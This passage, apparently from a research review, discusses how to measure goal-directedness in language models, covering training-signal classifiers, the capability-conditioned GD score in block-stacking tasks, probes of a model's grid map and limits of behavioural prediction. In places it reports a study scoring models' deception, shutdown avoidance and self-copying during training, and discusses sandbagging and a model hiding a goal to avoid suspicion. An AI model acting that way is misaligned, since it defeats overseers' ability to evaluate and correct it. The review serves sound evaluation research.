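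The analogy is also flawed because removing most of the rewards from a decision process can change which policy is best, while computing the loss on one random token per text doesn't change where the loss has its minimum. Suppose a text has three tokens, on which the model's losses are 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 nats. The all-token loss is their average, 1.4. The one-token loss is equally likely to be any of the three, so it also averages 1.4. Over many updates, both losses therefore push the weights in the same average direction, but the one-token loss is noisier and uses less of each text.

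(A sentence in the paper's appendix describes the code as taking the *last* tokens, though the code itself and the rest of the paper have random ones. The last tokens of a GSM8K solution contain the answer, so that version would have had a different minimum. It would still have been a loss for predicting fixed text.)

The noise could explain the ordering, since ten-token updates are noisier than all-token updates and less noisy than one-token updates. The classifier may simply have detected noisy training, or how much each model had learned. Other work makes this plausible. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that copies of a model could be told apart when their fine-tuning differed only in the order of the data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an AI agent could identify what a model had been fine-tuned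 for when given the differences between its activations before and after fine-tuning. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may be overfitting to the fine-tuning process.

Grading fewer tokens also doesn't give the model anything to plan for. *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, an essay by the *FAQ*'s author, argues that systems seem like agents when they take intermediate steps that they don't value for their own sake. In Xu and Rivera's sparse training, the text is fixed in advance, so the model's prediction for one token can't make a later token easier to predict. The essay describes a change to training that would create such steps, in which the model writes a long passage, a critic grades it, and the early tokens are credited with the later grades.

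Xu and Rivera ran one test beyond next-token prediction, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The one-token classifier labelled a DPO model as sparse with about 66% accuracy. They regard this as tentative support, because DPO gives one signal for a whole sequence. In an earlier post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, Xu had guessed that DPO models would not look very coherent, where "coherent" means resembling policies trained on sparse rewards. The responses in DPO are also fixed text, so this result can't distinguish between the two readings either.

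Dense training can produce models that carry out long tasks. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran base models as software agents by having them continue a log of actions and results that opened with a few steps from another model's attempt. The best base models fixed 38 to 39% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, on a single try. For a model that Qin and colleagues trained themselves, success rose from 10% to 27% over the stage of pretraining that added longer texts and records resembling agents' work. The training signal covered every token throughout. These figures measure ability, and the *FAQ*'s author could attribute the goal to the programmer in the log. Even so, whether dense training keeps goal pursuit out of a model's behaviour depends partly on the text the model learns to continue.

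### Before and after reinforcement learning

One check that would take little compute is to repeat the one-token training with much larger batches of text, which average out the noise. If the model's score fell to the level of the dense models, the classifier had been measuring noise.

A fuller experiment would score a base model, then train two copies of it. The first would learn by reinforcement learning on outcomes, for example receiving a reward only if a program it wrote over many steps passes its tests. The second would learn to predict the first copy's successful transcripts, token by token. If the two copies behaved alike on new tasks, a measure of goal-directedness should score them about equally. A classifier that scored the second much lower in that case would be detecting how the model had learned. If the copies behaved differently, for instance because only the first found another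 route when its usual one was blocked, that would be evidence that dense training produces weaker goal pursuit.

No published work appears to have computed G before and after training of this kind. The nearest study, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), followed the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think through its later training, including reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. At each stage, the study tested the model on 76 scenarios that could prompt a model to deceive, avoid shutdown or copy itself. In one, a model managing a delayed project must report to a boss who may replace it. A judge model, GPT-4o, marked such behaviour in 25.0% of responses after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The rate was 38.2% after DPO, 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end. In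 a larger model from the same family, it fell from 35.5% after supervised fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

The fall is evidence against the idea that rewarding outcomes makes a model steadily more power-seeking, but it is little evidence about goal-directedness, because a model could pursue correct answers more firmly while writing less about avoiding shutdown. The rates are also rough, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of responses on average and on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, which could explain some of the fall if later checkpoints reasoned at greater length.

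Their comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning and omits the step from the base model, which may matter most for a classifier that reads activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how accurately a simple classifier could read information about the preceding text from the activations of OLMo-2-7B. Accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through DPO and reinforcement learning. An evaluator who scored only the base and final models could therefore attribute to reinforcement learning a change that came from supervised fine-tuning, which normally has a training signal on every token of the example answers.

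## How far chat models use their abilities toward a given goal

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. MEG cannot distinguish these cases. For example, a mouse with poor eyesight and a mouse that sees perfectly but cares little for cheese both score 0.19 nats if they walk towards the cheese four times in five.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to measure unwillingness separately from inability. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they computed it for eight chat models. Their score, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is a model's performance as a share of what its measured abilities would allow, counted from random behaviour:

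GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R\*] − E[R₀])

Here R is the model's return, which measures how well it did the task. R₀ is the return of a policy that picks actions at random, R\* is the return of the best policy available to an agent with the model's abilities, and E is the average. A score of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the evaluator has misjudged the model's abilities.

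A model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly. If it is poor at measuring blocks, it will often choose the wrong ones for a tall tower, but it still scores 1 if it chooses as well as its measurements allow. A model that is excellent at measuring but measures each block only once can build the same towers and score much lower.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a system's goal from its planning errors. GD instead takes the goal from the prompt and uses separate tests to estimate the model's skill. It counts any remaining shortfall as unwillingness, so the score's accuracy depends on those tests.

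### Blocks of unknown height

The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could reason in writing before each action, such as picking up or measuring a block, and the program then reported the result. Measurements were noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The instructions stated this and allowed unlimited measurements.

There were four main tasks, each with smaller tests of the abilities it needs.

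| Task | What the model has to do | Separate tests of ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height | Estimating one block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, say how to split the blocks into two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible | Listing possible splits, calculating the shorter tower's height, picking the best split from a list |
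| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The Cognitive Effort tests, plus building towers to order |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, the program replaces the model's action with a random one 20% of the time. It also inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia passage into 20% of its reports, because resisting distraction is characteristic of goal-directed behaviour in people.

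Repeating a measurement helps a lot at first, but the hundredth reading adds almost nothing. Suppose that two blocks are 8.5 and 7.5 cm high. A model that relies on its readings ranks them wrongly about 19% of the time with one reading of each block, and about 2% of the time with five.

### Simulating full use of ability

Nobody can observe R\* directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulated it 10,000 times for each task and setting. For Information Gathering, each round takes the block heights from one of the model's real games. It adds to each height an error drawn at random from the model's own errors in the height-estimation test, picks the two blocks that now look tallest, and records their true combined height. A random pair of blocks from the same game supplies R₀. (A commenter on a forum post about the paper wondered how the calculation could work with only one subtask. It applies that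 subtask to every block and assumes that the model can then pick the two largest numbers.)

The following case uses invented numbers. Three blocks are 9, 7 and 5 cm high, so the possible towers are 16, 14 and 12 cm, and a random choice averages 14. When height estimation is its only task, the model is always off by 1.2 cm, too high half the time and too low the other half. The simulated builder goes wrong only when the 7 cm block looks like 5.8 and the 5 cm block looks like 6.2, which happens one time in four. It then builds the 14 cm tower instead of the 16 cm one, so

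E[R\*] = 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 14 = 15.5 cm.

In the real task, the model builds the 16 cm tower 60% of the time and the 14 cm tower otherwise, an average of 15.2 cm. Its score is

GD = (15.2 − 14) / (15.5 − 14) = 0.8.

A model that could estimate heights perfectly but built the same towers would score 1.2/2 = 0.6. A model that built the same towers but made large enough errors in the height test to bring E[R\*] down to 15.2 would score 1. All three models perform identically, so their scores differ only because E[R\*] differs.

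The formula becomes unstable for weak models. If a model using its full ability would build towers only 14.1 cm tall, a chance difference of 0.1 cm in the height of the towers it actually builds would change its score by a whole point.

For the tasks with two towers, the simulation first draws the number of splits that the model listed in the separate test and generates that many at random. It then adds the model's calculation errors and takes the split that looks best. Next, it moves some blocks to the other tower to match the model's errors in picking from a list and, if the task involves building, moves more to match its building errors. In the Combined task, the simulated builder also works from estimated heights.

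This procedure assumes one sensible strategy, so it may not find the best policy that a model's abilities allow. In one run with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, took three more readings of each of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best tower, at 19.1 cm. The simulation measures every block equally, so a model that concentrates its measurements on the blocks that seem tallest could in principle score above 1.

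### Eight models in spring 2025

Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models from Google DeepMind (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three GPT models from OpenAI (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o) and two Claude models from Anthropic (3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). They ran each model in March and April 2025 with three, four and five blocks, using 30 random seeds per task and subtask. The scores describe that generation of models, which is now old.

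Most of the chat models did not fully use their abilities. The shortfall was largest when the model had to gather information, and no model clearly reached a score of 1 on Information Gathering or the Combined task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. *GDM paper*, a forum post about the study, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, but doesn't specify the task.

Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to estimate a block's height. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then wrote "for now, I'll proceed". The towers it built were not the best available. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet only had to estimate one block's height, it took five measurements and answered 5.04 cm for a block of 5.10 cm.

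Taking fewer measurements is not necessarily a fault, because choosing the tallest pair requires only a ranking, while the height test requires a number. Gemini 1.5 Pro's successful run shows that a few well-chosen measurements can be enough. Everitt and colleagues accept that fewer measurements would have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks optimally, but most did not.

The difference between GD and performance is clearest in the Plan and Execute task. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD scores because they built towers about as well in it as in a separate test of that skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers in the separate test but did no better than the other models in Plan and Execute, which lowered their GD scores.

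The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues then compared this order with two simpler signs of persistence. One is the falling-tower test, in which a model tries to stack 15 blocks, but a simulated wind knocks the tower down partway, and the model can then stop or start again. An older version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, on the grounds that the task might not be feasible in such wind. Gemini 1.5 Pro started again after its tower fell at 11 and stacked all 15. Ranking the models by average tower height gave the same order as their goal-directedness scores, except among the Gemini models.

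The other sign was the median number of readings in the height test, which also matched, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The mean showed much less of a pattern because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. This is a problem for any measure based on persistence, since a model in a loop takes many readings without pursuing a goal.

Similar rankings are good evidence that GD reflects some stable property of the models. They are weaker evidence that this property is willingness, since lacking an ability that the subtasks didn't measure could also lower a model's scores on every task. All the tests involved blocks, whereas Everitt and colleagues would ideally like hundreds of tasks across tens of domains.

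Adding "really go for it" to the instructions improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's towers in Information Gathering, and telling it that nothing mattered made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed far below its simulated full ability, which is surprising because its average score was close to 1. The remaining gap may come mainly from the games with five blocks. The effect of encouragement is also hard to see in individual runs. In the two sample transcripts of the height test, the discouraged and encouraged models each took five readings.

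### Unwilling or unable

GD relies on the assumption that models use more of their ability on a small task than on a large one. If a model also uses less than its full ability on the subtasks, the evaluator underestimates that ability and the model's GD score comes out too high. Everitt and colleagues argue that the results support the assumption, because if it were false, the models would either have scored 1 or have done worse only because the conversation was longer.

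In a test of the effect of conversation length, the Gemini models went through the subtasks in a single conversation, estimating the height of each block in turn and then building the towers. They often did about as well as the separate tests predicted, and generally better than when they received the whole task at once, so length does not explain most of the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, as it did worse in long conversations on the Combined task with four or more blocks.

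However, taking a model through the steps also removes the need to plan, so the improvement could come from easier planning or from a greater willingness to measure carefully. GD requires that the model knows how to combine the subtasks, because otherwise a planning failure looks like a lack of motivation. Everitt and colleagues found from the logs that models nearly always had the right general approach. But for the three tasks with two towers, they had to add a hint before all the models reliably understood that their first idea might not be the best. They told the models in the instructions that the problem effectively required checking every possible arrangement.

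One of the published transcripts shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a failure. In the Combined task with three blocks, Gemini 1.5 Flash estimated the heights as about 6, 8 and 6 cm. The best answer was to leave the 8 cm block alone and stack the other two, making the shorter tower 8 cm. The model instead calculated the total as 20 cm, aimed for two towers of 10, and paired the tallest block with a short one, which left a 6 cm block as the shorter tower. Later in the run it wrote that it was having trouble planning several steps ahead. It could have found the best answer by comparing the three possible splits, without more measurements, but the transcript doesn't show whether it was unable to make that comparison or could have but didn't.

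Studies of how models explore suggest another explanation for the missing measurements. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes poor exploration to training that typically rewards agents for completing a task in few interactions. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) supports this with an experiment that let models explore simulated environments without a task and measured the share of important objects, places and states they found. For the small open model Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning on tasks cut that share from 28.5% to 18.8%. A model trained this way may stop measuring early out of habit, even when the prompt gives it good reason to continue.

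It is also unclear whether knowing when to stop depends on willingness. *CaRT* (2025) treats it as a skill that models can learn, for instance in medical diagnosis, where a model should stop asking questions once it has enough information. If that is right, Gemini 1.5 Pro's "for now, I'll proceed" may show poor judgement about when evidence is sufficient, and an evaluator should test that judgement as another subtask. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports that models did consistently worse than simple programs that explore first and then use what they found. When searching for the highest point on a landscape, the models often settled early on a minor peak and spent most of their remaining attempts nearby. That study scored performance, so it can't distinguish unwillingness from a lack of skill either.

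Agents can also stop too late. *JET* (2026) studies agents that answer questions about software projects and keep exploring after they have enough information. To find the right stopping point, it has the agent answer several times after every step and looks for the earliest step at which the average score peaks. Later steps use resources without improving the answer. In the block world, GD doesn't penalise extra measurements, even a thousand of them. A similar check there would show whether a model stopped measuring while its choice of blocks was still improving, which is more informative than the number of measurements it took.

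### Goals the prompt did not set

GD scores a model only on the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring blocks precisely. They compare this to people and animals, who always weigh an explicit goal against background ones such as saving energy. A low score can therefore mean either that a model is weakly goal-directed in general or that it is strongly directed at a different goal.

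A high score leaves the same question open. A model with a hidden goal acquired in training could score 1 on every task by doing its assigned work well to avoid suspicion. A goal-agnostic model could also score 1 by pursuing whatever goal the prompt supplied. GD is therefore a poor test for the unconditional preferences discussed in the *FAQ*.

*GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low score could be a warning sign of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in an evaluation). The score can give this warning only if the model underperforms more on the main task than on the subtasks. In the invented example, the perfect measurer scores 0.6. If it deliberately gave poor answers in the height test too, so that its apparent full ability fell to 15.2 cm, its score would rise to 1.

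Examining a model's activations is one way to reduce the dependence on subtask performance. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that limited ability can look like a lack of goal pursuit, and evaluates a model's actions partly against beliefs decoded from its activations.

### Longer tasks and newer models

No published work appears to have computed GD for the models of 2026. Repeating the block tasks might not reveal much, because *GDM paper* considers them mostly saturated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores above 95% on them, so a more goal-directed successor could barely score higher. Better tests would use tasks on which current models still fall short of their abilities.

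Tasks that can be used to measure GD are hard to find, because the task must split into parts and a formula must predict success on the whole from success on the parts. Such a prediction is simple for building a tower of five blocks, but nobody can reliably predict the result of a day's work on a large program from separate tests of reading code, fixing bugs and writing tests.

Performance on long tasks has improved quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this with the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two highest scorers on the block tasks, at around 50 minutes, and found that the figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for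 METR, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The time horizon measures performance, so in the GD formula it gives information about E[R] but not E[R\*]. A model with a 10-hour horizon might be using its full ability, or it might be capable of 40-hour tasks but give up early. An increase in the horizon could come from more ability, more persistence or both. The hours also need careful interpretation as a measure of performance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

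A long time horizon can't replace GD, because GD is about a model's failures. By definition, a model at its time horizon fails half the time, and those failures could come from a lack of ability or from stopping too soon. The essay *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that succeeding at long tasks in a world full of surprises is more or less the same as behaving as if one wants things. For example, a chess program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the game towards checkmate. On this argument, the distinction between ability and its use matters less as tasks get longer. The argument is persuasive about successes, since a model that completes a day's work despite errors and dead ends must have kept returning to the task, whatever produced that persistence.

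### Adapting the test to a base model

All eight models in the study were chat models. The paper mentions "base models" when describing how it turned them into interactive agents, but by this it means the underlying chat models. The test gives the model a system message describing it as an agent, a task addressed to it and a program that answers each of its actions. A chat model responds by attempting the task, whereas a base model continues the document, perhaps by building a tower, adding more instructions or writing the program's answers itself.

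Everitt and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in models trained to reason at length before answering. These models often invented the environment's responses, which made them hard to evaluate systematically. For a base model, an evaluator could stop the model after each action and insert the real response. The prompt could be a log already under way, as in Qin and colleagues' tests of base models on software problems.

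The opening of the log would partly determine the score. A good continuation will probably measure the next block five times if the builder in the log has done so for each earlier block, and will be careless if the builder has been careless. The evaluator would therefore be measuring the GD of a persona, and the comparison would be valid only if the subtasks featured the same persona. Comparing scores from careful and careless logs would show how much of the score came from the prompt. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

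A base model has no overall GD score across all prompts, because the formula requires a given goal and most text does not give one. Choosing a goal for the model can produce odd results. Suppose an evaluator estimates a base model's chess ability from its moves in records of strong games, then scores its moves in records of beginners' games against that ability. If the model imitates beginners accurately, it will blunder often and get a low GD score for the goal of winning. By this measure, the model is failing to use an ability it has, even though an accurate predictor should blunder in those games.

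## A language model navigating a grid, judged by its own beliefs

A model that misreads a map can take a wrong turn even when it is fully directed at reaching its destination, and a purely behavioural measure will give it a lower score for that turn. GD accounts for limited ability by testing the parts of a task separately, but it doesn't show what the model believed about the situation when it chose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues (2026) try to decode a model's beliefs about its surroundings from its activations, then check whether its moves make sense given those beliefs.

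*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two often lets an observer infer the third. A language model's beliefs and goals are usually both unknown. Arghal and colleagues state the goal in the prompt and record the actions, so if the model has adopted that goal, only its beliefs remain to be inferred.

### Moves compared with the shortest route

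Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in writing before it answers, on square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side, written as text with one symbol per cell. They showed it the whole grid and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The grids ranged from open spaces with no walls to mazes with no loops. They used ten grids for each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

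The model could see the whole grid because early trials with part of it hidden produced failures that were hard to interpret. In those trials, GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for known dead ends. The stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking avoided the walls but also went into dead ends.

The reference policy comes from A\*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes. A move counts as correct if it lies on any shortest route. The model moved correctly 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Accuracy fell from 100% in open rooms to 66.6% in the mazes, and the model's choices became less predictable on harder grids, which is how a system with a goal and limited skill would behave.

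A reasoning model's final token probabilities are a poor estimate of its policy when computing MEG. Once the model has reasoned its way to a move, it gives that move's token a probability close to 1, even if another run would have led to a different move, so these probabilities make it look almost deterministic. Arghal and colleagues therefore estimated the policy by counting moves over repeated runs.

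Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes preserve the length of the shortest route, and none made a significant difference to the scores across 300 pairs of grids. They conclude that the model responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

However, this test can miss a directional bias. Suppose a model is better at going right than left. Reflecting the grids makes some of them harder for this model and others easier. If starts and goals are placed randomly, the gains and losses cancel out, and the average difference is close to zero despite the bias. A more informative test would compare the size of each change, whether a gain or a loss, with the variation between repeated runs on the same grid.

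### A useless key

Arghal and colleagues then added objects to the grid. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were correct.

Another version kept the key but removed the door. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Fewer than 3% of all its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those headed towards the key. On open ground, about half of all possible moves bring the model closer to any given cell, so the baseline for that 75% is nearer 50% than zero.

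A third version had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, which suggests it preferred that route. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt competes with associations from training. Keys usually help players progress in games, and the model may not consistently suppress that association when a key is useless. If so, this slightly supports the device hypothesis for predictors, because a rule that continues text like its training data would favour picking up keys whatever the goal.

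A simpler explanation is that the model may have been responding to a hint in the prompt. The instructions for these grids explain what keys do and include a line, marked as important, about picking up the key before trying to open the door. Replacing the key with an invented object that follows the same rules would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the association with games while keeping the hint.

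### Reading a map from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a model's activations. Arghal and colleagues gave their probe the coordinates of one cell and the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model starts to reason. The probe predicts whether that cell contains the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, with a fifth label for the padding around smaller grids. Repeating this for every cell produces what they call a cognitive map.

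Arghal and colleagues report that a probe with a hidden layer labelled about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear probe, which can only add up weighted inputs, reached 39% at best. They take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

That doesn't follow, because a linear probe of this design couldn't read a map from the activations however they encoded it. The probe scores each cell by adding a term from the activations to a term from the cell's coordinates, so a change in the activations shifts the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell. Locating the goal requires comparing its position with the cell's, which the probe couldn't do even if the activations contained the goal's coordinates as two plain numbers. The linear probe did much better at predicting the distance to the goal, which involves no cell coordinates. Before the model reasoned, the probe's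 average error was 3.4 steps, compared with 3.2 for the non-linear probe.

The decoded maps are blurred. On the largest grids, the non-linear probe correctly labels the goal's cell 87% of the time, but it labels about a dozen cells per grid as the goal, and only 7% of those labels are correct. Some of this blur may come from the probe's training. Arghal and colleagues repeated the rarer examples until all labels were equally common, which trained the probe to predict far more goals than a grid contains. When they picked the single most likely cell for the agent and for the goal, the choice was correct about 80% of the time on the smallest grids and 20 to 40% on the largest. On average, it was less than two steps from the true cell.

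### Moves that suit the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues compared each move with the shortest routes on both the real grid and the decoded one. Suppose the goal is straight above the agent, but the decoded map puts it one column further right. Moving right is then wrong on the real grid but correct on the decoded one. The recovery figure is the percentage of moves wrong on the real grid that are correct on the decoded one. It averages 57.9% over the five grid sizes, and ranges from 88.4% on grids with few walls to 37.4% in the mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures reflect an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

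But the decoded map should also explain the correct moves. The published rates for the smallest and largest grids imply the following split per 100 moves.

| The move is correct on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both grids | 88.8 | 65.7 |
| The real grid only | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| The decoded grid only | 1.3 | 12.8 |
| Neither | 1.4 | 8.5 |

On the smallest grids, the decoded map explains 1.3 moves that the real grid doesn't, but it makes 8.5 sensible moves look like mistakes. On the largest grids, the two numbers are about equal. Averaged over all sizes, 86.9% of moves are correct on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. So by Dennett's standard of predictive success, attributing the decoded beliefs to the model works slightly worse than assuming it sees the grid as it is.

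Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking one cell from a blurred map discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted more moves than the real grid did. But extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as correct, as would a long list of goals with no prior. A fairer test would weight each position by the probability the probe assigns it, then score the resulting predictions in nats.

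The recovery figure also lacks a chance baseline. There are only four moves, and often two are equally good, so even a map with the goal in a randomly wrong place would make some of the model's errors look correct. A researcher could estimate the baseline by shifting the real goal as far as the decoded one was off, but in a random direction, and recomputing the figure. A recovery rate well above that baseline would be good evidence that the model shares the map's errors. Otherwise, some of the "mistaken beliefs" may be mistakes by the probe, which was trained to predict the true grid rather than the model's beliefs about it.

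This distinction would matter even more for personas. In the story about the vice-president's job, Linda may believe that David wrote her a warm reference, while the model writing the story has the information that he didn't. A probe trained to predict the facts of the story would recover the model's information, so judging Linda's next step by her own beliefs would require a probe for what characters believe. Arghal and colleagues tested neither personas nor a base model.

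### Decoded plans and copied activations

Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The network outputs all ten moves at once, so it cannot build a plausible route by extending its own earlier guesses. The best version predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the model's activations before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from its activations after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time from the activations before reasoning.

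Random guessing would get all five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat. A shortest route through an open room uses at most two directions, and guessing between those two would get all five moves right 3.1% of the time. So there is some evidence of a plan, though less than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

After the model reasoned, sequences of five or more moves became harder to decode, and the map's accuracy dropped from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the activations from describing the surroundings towards selecting the next move.

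These results show what a probe can find. To test what the model uses, Arghal and colleagues ran it on two versions of a 7 × 7 grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, so that no move was best in both. They then copied activations from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the copied activations contain the belief behind the move, the model's move should change.

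Copying activations at a single layer, one of the network's successive stages of processing, never changed the move in 456 runs, but copying them at all layers did. The paper's main text lists only two places where this worked, the tokens of the grid and the last token before the answer. Success was almost guaranteed in both, because copying every layer at the grid's tokens is close to showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer at the last token also copies the answer. If those were the only places where it worked, it failed at the end of the prompt, where the map came from. The appendix, however, states more broadly that copying all layers always worked.

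The model may therefore not use the decoded map at all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never access. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found a case of this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*. They gave open models long random walks through a hidden grid whose cells were named with arbitrary words. The models' activations came to reflect the layout, yet the models did poorly when they had to infer from examples that the answer was the word two cells below. Most did much better when the prompt gave each word's coordinates.

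Even when a probe works well, the information it decodes can differ greatly from the information the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features and studied a probe for truthfulness. Only about 12% of the features that best matched the probe were also among those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing these shared features flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, while removing features that only matched the probe flipped about 6%.

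Better evidence would come from changing where the activations place the goal on the grid and checking whether the model heads for the new place. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*. Models read that Alice has a daughter Beth and Beth has a daughter Carol. The researchers then replaced the activations at Beth's name with those at the name of Eve, who had the same position in another family. The models answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching middle layers reliably shifted a model's answers to spatial questions. The failure of single-layer patching on the grid doesn't rule out a similar result there, since the information may be spread over many layers. The model can also look back at the written grid while it reasons, so it may not need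 a summary at the end of the prompt.

### How far behaviour can predict behaviour

Arghal and colleagues justify looking inside the model partly by citing a mathematical result about the limits of observing only its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about a system's choices in one environment after watching it in another.

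The assumptions mostly favour the observer. The system acts as if it had a causal model of the world, and it picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. It is also "grounded", meaning its model is right about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer also knows these effects and can see the utility, so the observer knows the system's goal.

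Now suppose that the new environment fixes some variable Z at a value z. If the system has no other information when it decides, the observer can rule out a decision d\* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z) × E_d[Y | z] > P_d\*(z) × E_d\*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d\*(z).

Here P_d(z) is how often Z had the value z in the old environment under decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left side is the worst d could do in the new environment, if utility were 0 in every case where Z used to have another value. The right side is the best d\* could do, if utility were 1 in every such case. The full theorem also accounts for the information available to the system when it decides.

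Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Of five equally common kinds of patients, two naturally have a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps both of these kinds, while treatment 0 helps only one. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug brings everyone to that blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the treatments affect the other three kinds of patients at that blood pressure. Treatment 1 could help as few as 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 could help as many as 20% + 60% = 80%, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the old data exactly, with a different treatment being better in each.

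If the system learns only that some variable now works differently, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much data there is. The observer can narrow the possibilities by watching the system in more environments, but has to consider more of them when unsure of the system's goal. If the system's real utility could be entirely unrelated to the one the observer sees, the observer can't use behaviour in the old environment to predict choices in the new one.

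Any score that depends only on observed behaviour must be the same for two systems that behave identically in the tests. Yet the two systems can make opposite choices in a new environment, even if they share a goal and pursue it perfectly. A MEG score or an agent–device posterior can therefore be correct for the tested prompts but a poor guide to others. GD has the same limitation, because its separate tests of ability also measure only behaviour. Decoded beliefs could help by showing which world model a system has, but only if the system acts on them.

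This uncertainty is separate from Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of telling goals from planning errors. Bellot and colleagues' observer knows the system's goal and knows that the system plans perfectly, but doesn't know what the system believes about situations it hasn't yet faced.

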